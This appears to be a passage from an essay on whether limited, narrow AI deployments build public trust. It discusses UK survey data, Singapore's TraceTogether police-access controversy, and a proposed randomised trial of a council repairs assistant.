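Most of this evidence concerns general chatbots, so it can't rule out that narrow tools would do better. The UK survey is weak evidence that they might not. Between 2022–23 and late 2024, concern rose about all six uses covered in both surveys, all of them narrow. Concern about welfare assessments rose from 44% to 59%. The samples differed somewhat, and the researchers advise caution in comparing them. If the rise is real, it may be because worry about AI in general spread to the narrow tools, rather than confidence in those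 tools spreading to AI in general.

None of these surveys compares the same places before and after a robotaxi service, an AI-supported screening programme or police face recognition arrived. The trends could therefore hide local effects. For example, people in a city where driverless taxis have run safely for a year might have become much more relaxed about them while national opinion became more negative for other reasons.

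It's also doubtful that trust should carry over. A woman whose cancer was found early with the help of AI has good reason to trust that screening programme, but no more reason than before to trust a chatbot's advice about her medication, because the chatbot is a different system that nobody tested in the same way. People who came to trust AI in general because of narrow successes would be making the same mistake as the user who saw the hard calculus problem.

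Trust in an institution differs from trust in a particular tool because it can extend to other tools. If a hospital tests its tools, publishes the results and withdraws the tools that fail, patients have a reason to trust the next one it introduces, whether narrow or general. A limited first project could earn that trust because its results are easier to check, provided the hospital keeps its word about the limits.

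### When a limited system turns out to have other uses

Singapore's TraceTogether programme used a phone app or a small portable device to record which people had been near one another during the Covid-19 pandemic. It wasn't an AI system, but it was a narrow one. Residents were slow to adopt it because of privacy worries. Use rose to almost 80% after the government promised to use the data only to fight the virus and made the programme compulsory for entering some public places, such as shopping malls, according to the Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021).

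On 4 January 2021 a minister, Desmond Tan, said that the police had the power to obtain any data for criminal investigations, including TraceTogether data (quoted in HKS Student Policy Review's *In TraceTogether We Trust*). Another minister said the police had used the data only once, in a murder investigation, according to The Vibes' *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data* (2021).

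According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2021), many TraceTogether users felt that Singapore's government had broken a promise, and some deleted the app or stopped using it. RSIS's *Some TraceTogether Users Upset with Govt’s Revelation on Police Access to Data* (2021) reports that others were restricting their use within days. Legislators later specified the offences for which the police could use the data, but CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust* argues that the controversy had already exposed deeper divisions.

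These accounts describe people's reactions but don't measure how much trust fell or whether people also lost trust in other government technology. The 80% figure doesn't measure trust either, because some people joined only so they could go shopping, though in December 2020 it would have looked like a great success for narrow deployment.

TraceTogether still did what it was built to do, but by the minister's account the police already had the power to take its data, so the government had promised a narrow purpose that the law didn't guarantee. A rule binding the police to that purpose would have given the promise some force. Respondents to the UK survey seem aware of this danger. Although 91% thought police face recognition beneficial, 56% worried that it would gather and share personal information.

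A general model that software restricts to repairs has another weakness, because the council could lift the restriction overnight. Tenants who trusted the tool because it dealt only with repairs would have been relying on the council to keep it that way. A purpose-built classifier protects them better because it can't start assessing their rent arrears, although the council could still give the repair records to another program that does.

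### How to test the claim directly

The experiments by Bansal and by Vafa and their colleagues each cover part of the question, but neither gives some people a specialist and others a generalist and then compares the results. A council could do that with its repairs service. It would use one general model throughout, so that differences in accuracy didn't confuse the comparison, and assign tenants at random to four groups:

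| | Answers only repair questions | Answers anything |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced as "the repairs assistant" | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Introduced as "a general AI assistant" | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the limit, and comparing the rows the effect of the name. The council would need about 800 people in each group, or 1,600 on each side of a comparison, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share of tenants who would use the assistant again. A fifth group could use a purpose-built classifier, though any difference in that group's results might reflect the classifier's accuracy as well as its scope.

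Researchers would measure the three outcomes separately. For acceptance, they would record whether tenants chose the assistant over the phone line, which would have to stay open. For calibration, they would give tenants practice cases, including some wrong answers, and compare how often they accepted right and wrong answers. For understanding, they would ask tenants which of 20 other jobs the assistant could do well, then test it on those jobs. Asking the same questions about an unrelated system, such as one that assesses benefit claims, would show whether tenants' trust had carried over and whether it was justified.

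To measure how a whole town's opinion changes, which an experiment with one assistant can't do, researchers could compare areas that get a service early with areas that get it later. Robotaxis and new screening programmes usually spread this way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of people who trust driverless cars rises from 40% to 52% in towns that get them and from 41% to 45% in similar towns that don't. The taxis would account for about eight points of the rise if trust would otherwise have risen equally in both groups of towns. If trust in "AI in general" rose by four points in both groups, the taxis would have raised trust in driverless cars but not in AI generally.

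The surveys should continue after the service changes. If the council later decided to use its repair records for another purpose, it could announce the decision and its reasons in advance. Researchers could ask tenants about the repairs tool, the council and AI before and after the announcement. Singapore made a similar change, but apparently nobody surveyed people before and after it.
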